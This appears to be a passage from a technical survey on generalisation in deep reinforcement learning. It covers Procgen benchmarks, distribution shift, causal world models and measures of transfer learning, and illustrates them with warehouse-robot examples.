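Part of the improvement came from sharper images. Agents in Procgen normally see images of 64 by 64 pixels, which make it hard to tell which way the player's fish is facing in the game Bigfish. Trumpp and colleagues got their best result at 112 by 112 pixels. With their preferred network, the sharper images barely changed the training scores but clearly raised the test scores. An agent can memorise the 200 training levels from blurred images, but it apparently needs to see small objects clearly to cope with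 new levels.

Averages over many games can hide complete failures in individual games. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) compares trained agents with a policy that presses buttons at random. In Heist, where the player collects keys to reach a gem, agents trained on 200 levels for 8 million steps had an average return of 2.88 on new levels, while the random policy averaged 3.15. Training for the full 25 million steps raised the agents' return on the training levels to 6.94, well above the random policy's 3.54, but did not change their return on new levels.

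Keshari also found that scores can depend on how the policy picks its actions. The tester can either sample each action from the policy's probabilities or always take the most probable one. In Miner, a digging game, the same trained networks averaged 5.93 on new levels with sampling and 0.60 without it, while random play averaged 1.17. In Fruitbot, always taking the most probable action worked better. Among the published Procgen codebases Keshari checked, eleven test on new levels. Nine of these never state the choice explicitly where they run the test, but all eleven use sampling for this type of agent, so their scores are at least consistent in this respect.

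Researchers have also begun to build successors. *PlayTrain* (2026) used a language model to write JavaScript versions of all 16 Procgen games and eight Atari games. It scores agents on eight held-out level seeds per game.

### Why the definition forbids further training

Kirk and colleagues' main reason for studying performance without further training is safety at first deployment. Deep reinforcement learning usually needs a lot of experience, and an agent can do damage while gathering it. Developers therefore have to do much of the training in simulation or on recorded data, and the policy has to be reasonably good from its first day of real work, even if the agent will keep learning. A parcel robot that needs 500 collisions to get used to a new floor is unacceptable even if it never collides with anything again.

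Audits are another reason to avoid further training. Before using a policy for high-stakes work, its owner may want engineers to verify its behaviour formally or inspect how it reaches its decisions, which Kirk and colleagues expect to be expensive. The engineers would probably have to repeat these checks after every update, because each one changes the policy. A policy that works in new environments without updates needs checking only once.

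These are good reasons to measure performance before any further training, but they don't show that an agent which improves later has failed to generalise. The audit argument matters only where somebody carries out audits. Kirk and colleagues don't claim more than this, and they see their approach as mostly complementary to research on agents that keep learning. They expect that real projects will often be able to relax the ban on further training, for example by collecting some data from the new site first. They also warn that the policy that performs best at the start may not be the one that learns best afterwards, so developers may have to choose between the two.

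### What the environments have to share

The definition only requires training and test instances to share the same set of actions. Kirk and colleagues concede that this almost certainly rules out any general guarantee. Suppose a green line on the floor marks the safe route in every training warehouse, but marks the forklift lane in every test warehouse. No training method could prepare a robot for this without information about the change.

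Kirk and colleagues also suggest that a version of the no-free-lunch theorem applies. David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all optimisation algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. By analogy, a change that improves generalisation in some settings may harm it in others. For example, teaching the robot to follow green lines more reliably helps where they mark the safe route but does harm where they mark the forklift lane. Kirk and colleagues don't prove this for reinforcement learning, but they conclude that researchers should say which kind of generalisation they are trying to improve.

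Procgen has some mild examples of this. Jesson and Jiang's changes raised the average score but lowered it in the game Plunder. The network that Trumpp and colleagues prefer, which averages over all positions in the image, does better overall than the older IMPALA network, but IMPALA often has an advantage in games where the view stays centred on the player. Neither case rules out general progress on a limited set of problems, since the averages over all 16 games did go up.

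To get a guarantee, researchers have to assume that the instances share some structure. Weltevrede and colleagues assume a symmetry. In their example, a robot arm has to reach a goal from a shoulder position anywhere on a circle around it. The agent trains with the shoulder in four positions, 90 degrees apart, and the test can use any position. Because the joints should move the same way from every angle, Weltevrede and colleagues could prove a limit on how far performance can fall short in the test. The limit gets tighter when the training positions are closer together, for example 45 degrees apart.

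The proof applies to policies trained to copy an already trained agent, and it assumes idealised, infinitely wide neural networks. It suggests that averaging the outputs of several copies and training them on more varied data should improve performance in unseen environments. Both methods also improved test performance in experiments where the proof's assumptions didn't hold.

Malik, Li and Ravikumar's *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* asks a more general question: how similar must environments be before an agent can efficiently learn a policy that works across them? In their model, all environments have the same states and actions, an episode lasts H steps, and returns lie between 0 and 1. For any given state and action, the rewards in two environments differ by at most ξ_r and the transition probabilities by at most ξ_tr. An older result, the simulation lemma, then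 limits how much the expected return V of a policy π can change from one environment to another:

|V₁(π) − V₂(π)| ≤ ξ_r H + ξ_tr H

If environments have identical transitions and episodes last 100 steps, a reward difference of at most 0.0001 per step changes returns by at most 0.01, so the agent can train in one environment and use the same policy in all of them. If rewards differ by up to 0.01 per step, the bound on the difference in returns is 1. The lemma then guarantees nothing, because 1 is the whole range of possible returns.

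The paper proves that the problem can become intractable at this point, even when a single policy is optimal from the starting state in every environment and each environment is easy to solve on its own. In the worst case, finding a policy with a good average return takes a number of trials on the order of min(|A|^H, 2^d), where |A| is the number of actions, H is the number of steps, and d is the number of features that describe a state and action. With two actions and 100 steps, |A|^H is about 10³⁰. Letting the agent practise in the test environment doesn't remove the difficulty, because earlier training can take exponentially many trials if it is to make that practice much faster than starting from scratch.

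Generalisation becomes tractable under the stronger assumption that one policy is nearly optimal from every state, not just the starting state. Suppose a warehouse robot can always earn the full return by turning right at the dock. If it turns left, it reaches two identical doors, with the parcel behind one in half the warehouses and behind the other in the rest. In any single warehouse, turning left looks as good as turning right, because one of the doors leads to the parcel, but no policy that turns left works in all the warehouses. The weaker assumption, which covers only the starting state, allows this case, but the stronger one rules it out because the shared policy would also have to do well after a left turn.

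Without such traps, the agent can build its policy one step at a time. At each step the paper's algorithm samples n environments, tries every action in each, and estimates the best return still available afterwards. It averages these estimates over the environments and keeps the action with the highest average. If the estimates are exact and the shared policy is exactly optimal, the result is within ε of the best possible average return, with probability at least 1 − δ, when

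n = (H² / ε²) log(2H|A| / δ)

For 100 steps, two actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, n is about nine million environments at each step, which is large but far smaller than 10³⁰.

This guarantee covers little of what the parcel robot faces, because it requires that the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state in every environment. Only the rewards can vary, which excludes a smoother floor or a new layout. The paper describes the result as "several steps removed from the practice of RL". Its impossibility result is also limited, because it concerns the worst case. Agents trained on 10,000 Procgen levels learned to play new ones, so those levels presumably have more in common than the weaker assumption requires.

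The paper suggests that the guarantee might extend to environments that look different if the agent could translate them into the same states. A self-driving car, for example, could translate the road signs of different countries into their meanings. But engineers seldom have such a translation in advance and usually have to learn it from data, and the paper's impossibility result also applies to learning the translation.

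## Generalisability as robustness to distribution shift

An agent that does well on new levels from its training generator may still fail outside the simulator. Generalisability can therefore also mean how well an agent's performance holds up when the distribution of situations changes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats this kind of robustness and generalisability as the same thing. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which NIST is now revising, defines "robustness or generalizability" as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". NIST took the wording from an international technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022.

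Read literally, this definition would cover a parcel robot that never leaves the dock. If every episode ends after 100 seconds, the robot's return is −1 in every warehouse, so no change of circumstances can lower it. A usable definition also needs to include a minimum level of performance.

By contrast, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) treat robustness and generalisability as separate requirements in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*. They define robustness as good performance in the worst case, under uncertainty or deliberate attack, and generalisability as the ability to handle unseen scenarios, such as a new city or season for a self-driving car. The two still overlap in their survey, because one of their reasons for studying robustness is that training and test environments differ.

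### What can shift

The starting states shift if every training episode began at the dock with no load, but a power cut leaves the parcel robot halfway down an aisle carrying a parcel. The observations shift if a mechanic remounts the camera ten centimetres lower. The dynamics shift if worn motors make the robot turn less for the same command. The rewards shift if the owner starts to penalise noise at night, so the fastest route is no longer the best.

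Xu and colleagues also discuss uncertain actions, where a noisy or failing motor does something other than what the policy chose. This has the same effect as a change in dynamics, since the same choice now leads to a different next state.

Robust reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the best worst case:

max_π min_{U ∈ F} J(π, U)

U is the uncertain part of the environment, F is the set of forms it could take, and J is the expected return. Suppose a fast policy gets a return of 0.7 on dry floors but crashes on wet ones and gets −1.1, while a cautious policy gets 0.4 on both. If 90% of floors are dry, the fast policy has the higher average return, 0.52 compared with 0.4, but its worst case is −1.1, while the cautious policy's is 0.4.

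A less conservative version assumes some knowledge of how likely each form is. If the owner knows that at least 85% of floors are dry, the fast policy averages at least 0.43, so it is the better choice by this standard too.

### Shifts caused by the agent's own actions

A warehouse robot can encounter distribution shift even if the warehouse stays the same, because its actions affect what it sees next. An image classifier's mistake on one photograph, by contrast, has no effect on which photograph comes next. If the robot has a 1% chance of taking a wrong action at each step, it will make at least one mistake in about 63% of 100-step episodes, and each mistake can lead it to a place where it has little or no training.

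Training makes the problem worse, because an agent that has found a good route stops visiting other places. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) show how this can teach an agent the wrong rule. Their agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a T-shaped maze and has to go to the goal of that colour at the far end. It receives a reward of 1 for the right goal, −1 for the wrong one and −0.1 for each step. The agent can remember the signal, and needs to while it is still exploring. Once it has settled on one path for green and another for purple, it can choose the goal from its location alone and no longer needs to remember the signal.

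The researchers then put ice in the middle of the maze, which made trained agents slip from one path to the other. The agents could no longer choose the correct goal, so their returns fell. The ice changes the dynamics, but it only moves the agent onto a path it could have taken in the original maze. Suau and colleagues call the false link between location and goal "policy confounding", because the agent's own policy creates it. They call coping with such detours "out-of-trajectory generalisation" and treat it as a special case of out-of-distribution generalisation.

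In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) left the environment unchanged. They trained 160 agents to control simulated walking bodies, then made each agent take over partway through another agent's successful run. An agent failed if the simulator ended the episode early, for example because the body fell over. The table shows average failure rates for two common training algorithms, SAC and PPO. The "own states" column gives the rate when agents continue from states in their own runs, and the last column gives the rate when they take over from other agents trained with the same algorithm.

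| Body | Algorithm | Own states (%) | Other agents' states (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | SAC | 0.9 | 38.0 |
| Humanoid | PPO | 3.9 | 81.6 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | SAC | 0.8 | 26.9 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | PPO | 0.0 | 70.1 |
| Hopper (one leg) | SAC | 0.4 | 32.6 |
| Hopper (one leg) | PPO | 0.9 | 56.5 |
| Ant (four legs) | SAC | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| Ant (four legs) | PPO | 1.0 | 3.5 |

The agents that had reached these states nearly always carried on without falling (first column of rates), so the states were recoverable. Each agent had learned to balance by holding its upper body in one particular posture, and it often fell when it had to correct another agent's posture. The four-legged body had low failure rates because it is hard to tip over. Results for the other bodies varied widely between agents.

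Lan and colleagues reduced the problem by sometimes starting training episodes from states the agent had visited earlier in training, when it behaved differently. This cut the failure rate of SAC agents by more than two-thirds in most settings, without more training steps. *Breaking Habits* (2025) cites the relay results as evidence of policy confounding.

### Unfamiliar states in Amidar

An agent can also meet a state that no sequence of actions could have produced. Sam Witty, Jun Ki Lee and colleagues built their definition of generalisation around this possibility in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which came out in 2018 and appeared in a journal version in 2021. They divide the states of one environment into three sets:

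- On-policy states are those the agent reaches by following its own policy from the usual start.
- Off-policy states are those that some other policy could reach, but this agent's policy practically never does.
- Unreachable states are valid under the rules of the environment, but no policy can reach them from the usual start.

Good performance on these sets is called repetition, interpolation and extrapolation respectively. (Kirk and colleagues use the last two words for settings such as friction.) In each case, the agent's estimate of its future return must be close to the return it actually gets, and that return must be close to the best possible.

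Witty and colleagues give a reason to test agents on unreachable states. An agent could store a separate value for every state in a table and visit every reachable state often enough to learn its correct value. It would pass the repetition and interpolation tests perfectly, but few people would say that it generalises, because it has only looked up answers. Only the test on unreachable states would reveal this. Unreachable states are also useful to an evaluator who has no record of the agent's training, since the agent may have visited any reachable state.

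The experiments used Amidar, a game in which the player moves along the lines of a grid, earns points the first time it covers each line segment, and dies if it touches any of five enemies. The agent was a deep Q-network with several later improvements. The researchers wrote their own version of the game so they could alter the board.

They produced off-policy states in three ways. First, four people played 30 games each, and the agent took over at set points between step 100 and step 900 in 75 of the recordings. Second, the agent took over from a differently trained agent. Third, the agent played normally, then had to make 10 or 20 random moves before it regained control.

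To create unreachable states, the researchers made one of five changes before play began. They also trained a separate benchmark agent on each change to see how well an agent could do with practice.

| Change to the board | Benchmark agent's reward (% of baseline) |
|---|---|
| Add one vertical line segment | 94 |
| Move one enemy 1 to 20 steps along its path | 74 |
| Remove one to four enemies | 14 |
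| Mark one to four segments as already covered | 77 |
| Start the player at a random place away from enemies | 90 |

The ordinary agent did worst with covered segments and random starts. It mostly stood still and often died without covering any segments. In one example, marking one segment as covered reduced its reward by a factor of ten, although the change left the agent at least as close to finishing the level. The benchmark agents reached 77% with covered segments and 90% with random starts, so the boards were playable. With enemies removed, even the benchmark agent reached only 14%, so a low score there is weaker evidence of a failure to generalise.

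The ordinary agent also overestimated its future reward in off-policy and unreachable states. In the unaltered game, its errors were small, and it underestimated about as often as it overestimated. Across the experiments, it collected less reward when its estimates were worse.

More varied experience helped most. An agent that began each training episode with 50 random moves beat the ordinary agent in every condition and earned almost twice as much reward after human play and on the altered boards. Smaller networks also helped, but performance on unfamiliar states fell slightly when training continued until the score stopped rising. These results come from one game and one family of learning algorithms, but Lan and colleagues later found the same weakness with other algorithms and on quite different tasks.

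Witty and colleagues count a change in the environment's rules as transfer learning. If an enemy starts in a new place, the agent can soon return to familiar states where its old policy works, but new rules for how enemies move may change the best action in those states. By this standard, the parcel robot generalises when it copes with starting in the wrong aisle, but coping with a smoother floor is transfer learning.

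### One environment or many

Bertoin and Rachelson (2022), in *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar distinction. They take generalisation proper to mean choosing good actions in unseen states of a single Markov decision process, just as a classifier has to label unseen images from the same source. They separate this from two problems that involve many environments, which they call "unrelated and much harder". Solving a robust Markov decision process means finding the policy with the best worst-case performance over possible transitions and rewards, while domain generalisation means finding the policy with the best average performance.

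On this view, new levels of a platform game are parts of one large state space, not new environments, as long as the dynamics and rewards stay the same. Kirk and colleagues would count each level as a separate instance, so the two accounts differ on how many environments an agent has encountered in the same Procgen experiment.

The boundary arguably depends on what the modeller puts into the state. If the state includes the floor's friction, a rough floor and a smooth one are also two parts of one large state space. Layout and friction still differ in practice, because the robot's camera shows the layout but not the friction. A single rule that links images to actions could therefore work in every layout, but the robot may need to brake early on one floor and late on another even when it sees the same image.

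Bertoin and Rachelson are concerned with observational overfitting, a term they take from Song and colleagues. An agent overfits in this way when its choices depend on visible features that correlated with progress in training but are irrelevant to the task. Song and colleagues found that agents trained on games such as Sonic attended to scenery that changed as the player advanced. The parcel robot would make the same mistake if it learned to put its parcel down whenever it saw a poster that happened to hang beside every training dock.

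Bertoin and Rachelson's remedy is a network layer that randomly swaps neighbouring positions in the network's internal map of the image during training. This makes it harder for the policy to rely on the exact location of an irrelevant detail. The layer outperformed earlier methods on new Procgen levels. They also tested it on a classifier trained on one collection of handwritten digits, and accuracy on a second collection rose from 81.6% to 91.2%. They acknowledge that this test mixes the two problems they want to separate, since the test digits are new and also come from a different source.

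### Bounded regret over a set of shifts

A formal definition of robustness to shift has to allow for new environments that are harder than the original one. If a new warehouse has very long aisles, even a perfect robot may earn a return of only 0.2 there. A robot that earns 0.15 has done well, although it earned 0.6 in the old warehouse. Regret accounts for this by subtracting the agent's return from that of the best possible policy in the same environment. This robot's regret is 0.05, whereas a robot that never leaves the dock and earns −1 has a regret of 1.2.

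Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, use regret to define successful adaptation. An agent adapts to a set of shifts Σ if, for every shift σ in Σ,

E[U | π_σ] ≥ E[U | π*_σ] − δ

U is the utility, which can be the return. π_σ is the agent's policy under shift σ, π*_σ is the best policy under that shift, and δ is the largest regret allowed. The agent receives a description of the shift but no further training. An agent without this description faces a harder task, so it needs at least the same knowledge.

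The paper represents the environment as a causal model, a graph in which arrows run from causes to effects, with probabilities for each variable given its direct causes. A shift is an intervention that changes some of the variables from outside, such as setting a variable to a fixed value or moving every object a metre to the left. A mixture applies several interventions with chosen probabilities. This definition excludes changes to the utility function, which the paper calls task shifts.

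Richens and Everitt proved that an agent that is optimal under all such mixtures must have learned the causal model of everything that affects its utility. If the agent is only nearly optimal, its policy determines an approximate model that may omit weak causal links. When δ is small, the errors in this model grow in proportion to δ. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find a policy with low regret under these shifts.

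The proof finds the point at which the agent changes its decision. Ceriscioli and Mohan, in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, give a numerical example that can be applied to a parcel robot waiting under one of two chutes. The robot scores 1 if the next parcel comes down its chute and 0 otherwise. Parcels from the north depot's trucks come down the left chute 70% of the time.

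Now suppose the robot learns that, with probability q, a north-depot truck will unload as usual and, with probability 1 − q, a worker will send the parcel down the right chute. Waiting on the left succeeds with probability 0.7q, so it is the better choice only if 0.7q > 0.5, or q > 5/7. An observer who sees the robot switch sides at q = 5/7 can calculate the hidden probability as 0.5 / (5/7) = 0.7. If the observer repeats this with a truck from the south depot and gets a different probability, the robot's choices have revealed that the depot must affect the chute.

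The theorem applies only when the best policy depends on the shift. If one chute were always the right choice, the robot could be perfectly robust without knowing anything about trucks. The theorem also excludes a few finely balanced environments in which a variable changes without affecting expected utility.

Here, "learned" means only that someone who could observe the agent's policy under every shift could reconstruct the causal model from it. This doesn't show that the network stores the model as a separate part or uses it to choose actions.

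The set of shifts is also very large. A variable with two values has four possible local interventions, including leaving it unchanged, so ten such variables allow more than a million combinations, before counting mixtures of interventions. Nobody has shown that a real agent is robust to a set this complete. Richens and Everitt expect that agents which handle fewer shifts must still have some causal knowledge, though less.

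A more serious limit for reinforcement learning was that the 2024 theorem covers only tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that determine its utility. The robot under the chutes meets this condition because its choice of place doesn't influence the parcel, but a robot that drives and lifts doesn't meet it. Ceriscioli (2026), in *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*, notes that the assumption rules out many real applications, even a sprinkler controller that earns its reward by making the lawn wet. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, removed this restriction and showed how to apply the result to sequences of decisions by an agent that sees only part of the state.

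An agent that doesn't know which shift has occurred must infer it. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes a planner that tracks the probabilities of states and shifts together. The parcel robot could use such a method to judge whether it skidded because the floor is smooth or its load is heavy.

A related theorem concerns new goals in an environment that stays the same. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue goals made up of as many as n steps, with a success rate at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its policy then determines every transition probability P to within

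√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most about 0.075, and the bound shrinks as the goals get longer. Even an optimal agent need not reveal any of these probabilities if it only has to bring about immediate results.

This theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state, never chooses at random and meets the standard on every goal. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the last condition with low average regret and allows random choices. When the agent sees only part of the state, Nayebi's result no longer guarantees that the agent's policy reveals the transition probabilities. It does show that the agent's memory must distinguish between histories that call for clearly different predictions in the tests, but the agent need not learn distinctions that the tests never require.

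### Novelty without shift, and shift without novelty

Generalisability is a property of the agent, whereas distribution shift is a relation between the training and test distributions. An engineer can establish that a new warehouse has smoother floors than the training warehouse before anyone has built a robot to work there, but can't tell from this how well a given robot will perform.

A situation can also be new to an agent without any distribution shift. New CoinRun levels from the training generator are one example, and rare events are another. Suppose one warehouse in 10,000 has a mezzanine. A robot trained in 200 warehouses drawn at random has a 98% chance of never having seen one. A mezzanine in a later warehouse from the same source would probably be new to the robot, even though the distribution hasn't changed.

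Performance can also drop under a distribution shift that does not test how the agent handles unfamiliar situations. Suppose the robot trained equally in bright and dark warehouses, earning 0.6 in bright ones and 0.2 in dark ones, for an average of 0.4. If the owner then uses it only in dark warehouses, its average falls to 0.2, even though it has met nothing new and behaves exactly as it did before. Its low return in the dark was already present in training.

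## Transfer learning and the lines drawn between it and generalisation

A robot that gets little reward in dark warehouses can train in them, and what it learned in bright ones may shorten that training. Researchers in transfer learning study when earlier learning helps in this way, and by how much. *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009) reviews the work on reinforcement learning agents. Psychologists had by then studied the same effect for over a century.

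Zhu, Lin and Zhou (2020), in *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write transfer learning as

π = φ(D_s, D_t)

In transfer learning, a learning procedure φ uses information from one or more source tasks, D_s, and information from the target task, D_t, to produce a policy π for the target. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which D_s is empty. For a parcel robot moved to a new warehouse, D_s might be everything it learned in the old warehouse, and D_t its experience during the first week in the new one. Transfer succeeds if the robot learns better with D_s than without it.

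To transfer knowledge without human help, an agent would have to choose a suitable source task, work out how it relates to the target, and then reuse what it learned. No method could reliably do all three when Taylor and Stone wrote their survey. In most of the work they reviewed, a person chose the source task.

### What an agent carries over

The most direct option is to reuse the policy. Engineers copy the trained network's weights and continue training from there. They can also reuse a value function, which estimates the return an agent can still expect from a given state or action, or a model, which is a learned version of the transition function that predicts where each action leads. They might also keep only the representation, the features the network has learned to detect in the robot's camera images, such as shelf edges and parcels, and let the robot learn again how to act on them.

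The best knowledge to transfer depends on what has changed. If the owner moves the loading dock to the other end of the building, the robot's old policy will take parcels to the wrong place, but its model of how it moves and turns will still be correct. Taylor and Stone describe a 1997 experiment in which the tasks differed only in their reward function. The agent reused its learned model and did better at the start, at the end and in total.

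Value functions are more fragile. Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues (2022) point out in *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* that a value is a sum of expected future rewards, so a change in one part of an environment can alter the values of states far away. In the warehouse, for example, moving the dock changes the value of almost every position.

Sometimes the two tasks have different actions. In Taylor and Stone's example, the Mountain Car agent gets a car that faces the other way, so "forward" pushes it in the opposite direction. The agent needs a mapping that pairs each new action with the old action that had a similar effect. If the new car has a handbrake and the old one didn't, the mapping can leave the handbrake out.

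The two surveys disagree about where transferred knowledge may come from. Taylor and Stone restrict transfer to what the agent itself learned, and treat learning by watching somebody else as imitation. Zhu and colleagues also include demonstrations by an outside expert, as long as the agent keeps learning from rewards. A parcel robot that starts from recordings of a skilled forklift driver and then learns from rewards is therefore an example of transfer only under Zhu and colleagues' definition.

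### Five measures of transfer

Taylor and Stone's five measures of transfer all compare an agent that has had earlier training with one that hasn't. Suppose two robots with the same learning algorithm train in a new warehouse. One has already trained in an older, more crowded warehouse, while the other starts from random network weights. The invented figures below are their average returns.

| Episodes in the new warehouse | Pretrained robot | Robot trained from scratch |
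|---|---|---|
| Before any practice | 0.1 | −1.1 |
| 1–100 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| 101–200 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 201–300 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 301–400 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 401–500 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The pretrained robot stops improving at 0.5 because it still slows down at every corner, as it had to in the crowded building.

**Jumpstart** is the difference in performance before any practice on the target, here 0.1 − (−1.1) = 1.2. It does not measure how the robots learn afterwards.

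**Final performance**, which Taylor and Stone call asymptotic performance, compares the levels at which the two agents settle. The pretrained robot settles 0.1 lower. It can be hard to tell whether an agent has finished learning, and waiting to find out may take too long.

**Total reward** is the sum of the returns from all practice episodes. The pretrained robot collects 100 × (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 210, and the other robot collects 30. This lead depends on how many episodes are counted. If both robots' returns stay at their final levels, the one trained from scratch gains 0.1 per episode on the other and catches up after another 1,800 episodes. Taylor and Stone therefore consider this measure most suitable for tasks with a fixed duration.

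**The transfer ratio** expresses the same lead as a proportion:

r = (total with transfer − total without transfer) / total without transfer

Here r = (210 − 30) / 30 = 6. (Taylor and Stone's list of measures describes a plain ratio of the two totals, which would be 7, but their formula subtracts the baseline first.) They warn that r changes if the designer adds a constant to every episode's reward. Adding 1 per episode raises the robots' totals to 710 and 530, and r falls to about 0.34. Subtracting 0.1 per episode instead makes the totals 160 and −20, and r becomes −9, although the pretrained robot's total is still 180 higher. None of the papers in their survey used this ratio.

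**Time to threshold** is the amount of practice an agent needs to reach a chosen level of performance. To reach 0.5, the pretrained robot needs about 300 episodes and the other robot about 400. To reach 0.2, they need about 100 and 300, so the saving doubles. The pretrained robot never reaches 0.6. Researchers have to choose the threshold, and their choice can determine which robot looks better.

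All these figures exclude the earlier training. If the pretrained robot spent 300 episodes in the old warehouse, it needed 600 in total to reach 0.5, compared with 400 for the robot that started from nothing. Whether the first 300 should count depends on why the robot did them. They can be ignored if it was working in the old warehouse anyway. But if the engineers used the old warehouse only to prepare the robot for the new one, those episodes should count, and the preparation wasted time.

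Training on an easier task first can reduce total training time. Taylor and Stone describe an experiment from 1985 in which a program learned to balance a pole on a cart. It started with a long, light pole, then moved to a shorter and heavier one, which is harder to balance. The whole sequence took less time than training on the hardest pole from the start. Evaluations of most of the later methods in their survey left out the time spent on source training.

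Taylor and Stone recommend reporting several measures, since a method can outperform another on some but not others. None of the five measures is suitable for comparing methods across domains, because each depends on the rewards and difficulty of the target task.

### Negative transfer

Negative transfer occurs when earlier training worsens performance on the target task. The pretrained robot shows negative transfer in final performance but not in jumpstart, total reward or time to reach a threshold of 0.5, so a claim of negative transfer means little unless the researcher names the measure.

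Negative transfer can also appear at the start of training. The robot that learned to follow green lines may crash more often than an untrained robot would where those lines mark the forklift lane. Choosing a source task that resembles the target is the obvious remedy, but resemblance is hard to measure. Taylor and Stone cite work from 2005 that proposed three measures of similarity between tasks and found that none was always best. No method they knew of could guarantee that a source task would help.

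Negative transfer differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which an agent loses older skills as it learns new ones. François-Lavet and colleagues treat forgetting as the main obstacle for agents that face one task after another. The parcel robot would show catastrophic forgetting if, after a month in the new warehouse, it could no longer work in the old one.

Earlier training can also make no difference. In one experiment, Jeen trained agents on a small, low-quality set of recorded experience and then on a larger, better one. After 250,000 learning steps on the better data, these agents did no better than agents trained only on that data. He concluded that retraining from scratch was currently the better strategy. Without the second group for comparison, he could not have known that the earlier training had not helped.

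### Practice on the target task

These definitions don't settle where transfer learning ends and generalisation begins. Researchers draw that line in several places, and three cases show how much depends on it:

- **A new layout.** The robot has trained in 200 simulated warehouses. It now works, without practice, in another warehouse from the same generator.
- **A real robot.** Engineers copy the same policy to a physical robot, which works in a real building without practice.
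- **A new job.** The robot has only ever fetched parcels. The manager asks it to stack them on pallets, and it learns to do so in an hour.

Kirk and colleagues write that generalisation and transfer learning both concern policies trained in one setting that work in another, but that transfer learning "generally assumes some form of extra training" in the target environment. Jeen similarly writes that typical transfer research gives an agent several episodes to adjust to the test environment, whereas zero-shot generalisation requires it to cope within its first episode.

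By this criterion, the new layout and the real robot are cases of generalisation, and the new job is a case of transfer. Kirk and colleagues call the step from simulation to reality a classic generalisation problem, but add that some methods for it use data from the real environment and so fall outside their definition. If the engineers let the physical robot practise for an afternoon before its first shift, the real robot becomes a case of transfer too.

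This criterion is useful because anyone with the training records can check it, though an agent that adapts within a single episode, without any change to its weights, is harder to place. Its weakness is that many people who study transfer don't accept it. Zhu and colleagues sort transfer methods by how much practice they need on the target. "Zero-shot" methods need none, "few-shot" methods need a little, and "sample-efficient" methods need less than learning from scratch would. Their field therefore includes agents that never practise on the target. Kirk and colleagues' use of "generally" allows for such cases, so their line is better read as a description of most transfer research than as a strict definition.

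### A target outside the source distribution

François-Lavet and colleagues identify transfer learning by the tasks rather than the training schedule. They write that the target environment should not belong to the distribution of source tasks. By this criterion, the new layout doesn't count as transfer, because it comes from the same generator as the training layouts. The real building does, because no simulator produced it, and so does stacking, which was never among the robot's tasks.

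Taylor and Stone make a similar distinction between transfer and multi-task learning. Multi-task methods assume that every task comes from one distribution, such as Mountain Car with friction drawn from a fixed range, while transfer methods may allow any source and target tasks. Their survey still covers multi-task methods, which they treat as closely related to transfer. Zhu and colleagues even allow the source and target to be the same task, for example when one agent passes its knowledge to another.

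The criterion is hard to apply to the real robot. Engineers often vary the simulator's colours, lighting and physics at random so that, in François-Lavet and colleagues' words, the real task may appear to the agent as "just another variation". The better this works, the less reason there is to place the real building outside the source distribution. An engineer can check whether the real floor's friction falls inside the range used in training, but there is no equivalent check for everything a camera might see.

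François-Lavet and colleagues do not apply their distinction strictly. They concede that in practice transfer learning is sometimes close to meta-learning, in which an agent trains on many tasks from one distribution so that it can learn new ones quickly. They also discuss moving from simulation to reality under transfer, but name generalisation as one of two ways to achieve it, the other being to retrain or replace parts of the agent. On this view, transfer is the problem the physical robot faces, and generalisation is one way of solving it.

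### A known boundary between two tasks

Another possible criterion is whether the boundary between the old task and the new one is known, since transfer requires a source and a target that someone can tell apart. When a robot skids off its usual route into an aisle it has never visited, the situation is unfamiliar but no new task has started, so "distribution shift" describes its problem better than "transfer".

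Both surveys of transfer learning contain a version of this idea. Taylor and Stone observe that transfer algorithms are typically told when a new task has begun, whereas a lifelong learning agent may have to notice the change itself. Zhu and colleagues draw much the same contrast. Neither survey uses it to separate transfer from generalisation, but it can be extended to do so.

Whether the three cases count as transfer depends on who has to know about the boundary. The engineers can identify it in all three, because they chose the test layout, moved the policy to a physical robot and asked for the new job. If it is enough for the engineers to know, all three can count as transfer, even the new layout, which is the standard example of generalisation in experiments such as Procgen. If the agent has to be told, only the new job qualifies, because the manager announces it, while the robot gets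 no signal that its layout is new or that it has left the simulator.

Neither version is a satisfactory definition. The engineers' version covers nearly every experiment with separate training and test sets. Under the agent's version, adding a signal indicating that the physical robot was in the real world would change its classification, even if the robot ignored the signal.

### One field with two names

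Rusu and colleagues do not distinguish generalisation from transfer learning, and describe generalisation across related but distinct environments as "also called transfer learning". Their list of approaches to transfer cites OpenAI's work on CoinRun and Procgen, so both a new layout and a new task count as transfer for them.

They studied three Atari games, Space Invaders, Breakout and Freeway, whose makers had included alternative versions to challenge human players. In Space Invaders, for example, the enemy's bombs can fall faster or zigzag, the player's shields can move, and the invaders can be invisible. Together, the three games gave 72 environments. Kirk and colleagues list Atari game modes among the environments suitable for testing generalisation, so the same software can be used to study both transfer learning and generalisation.

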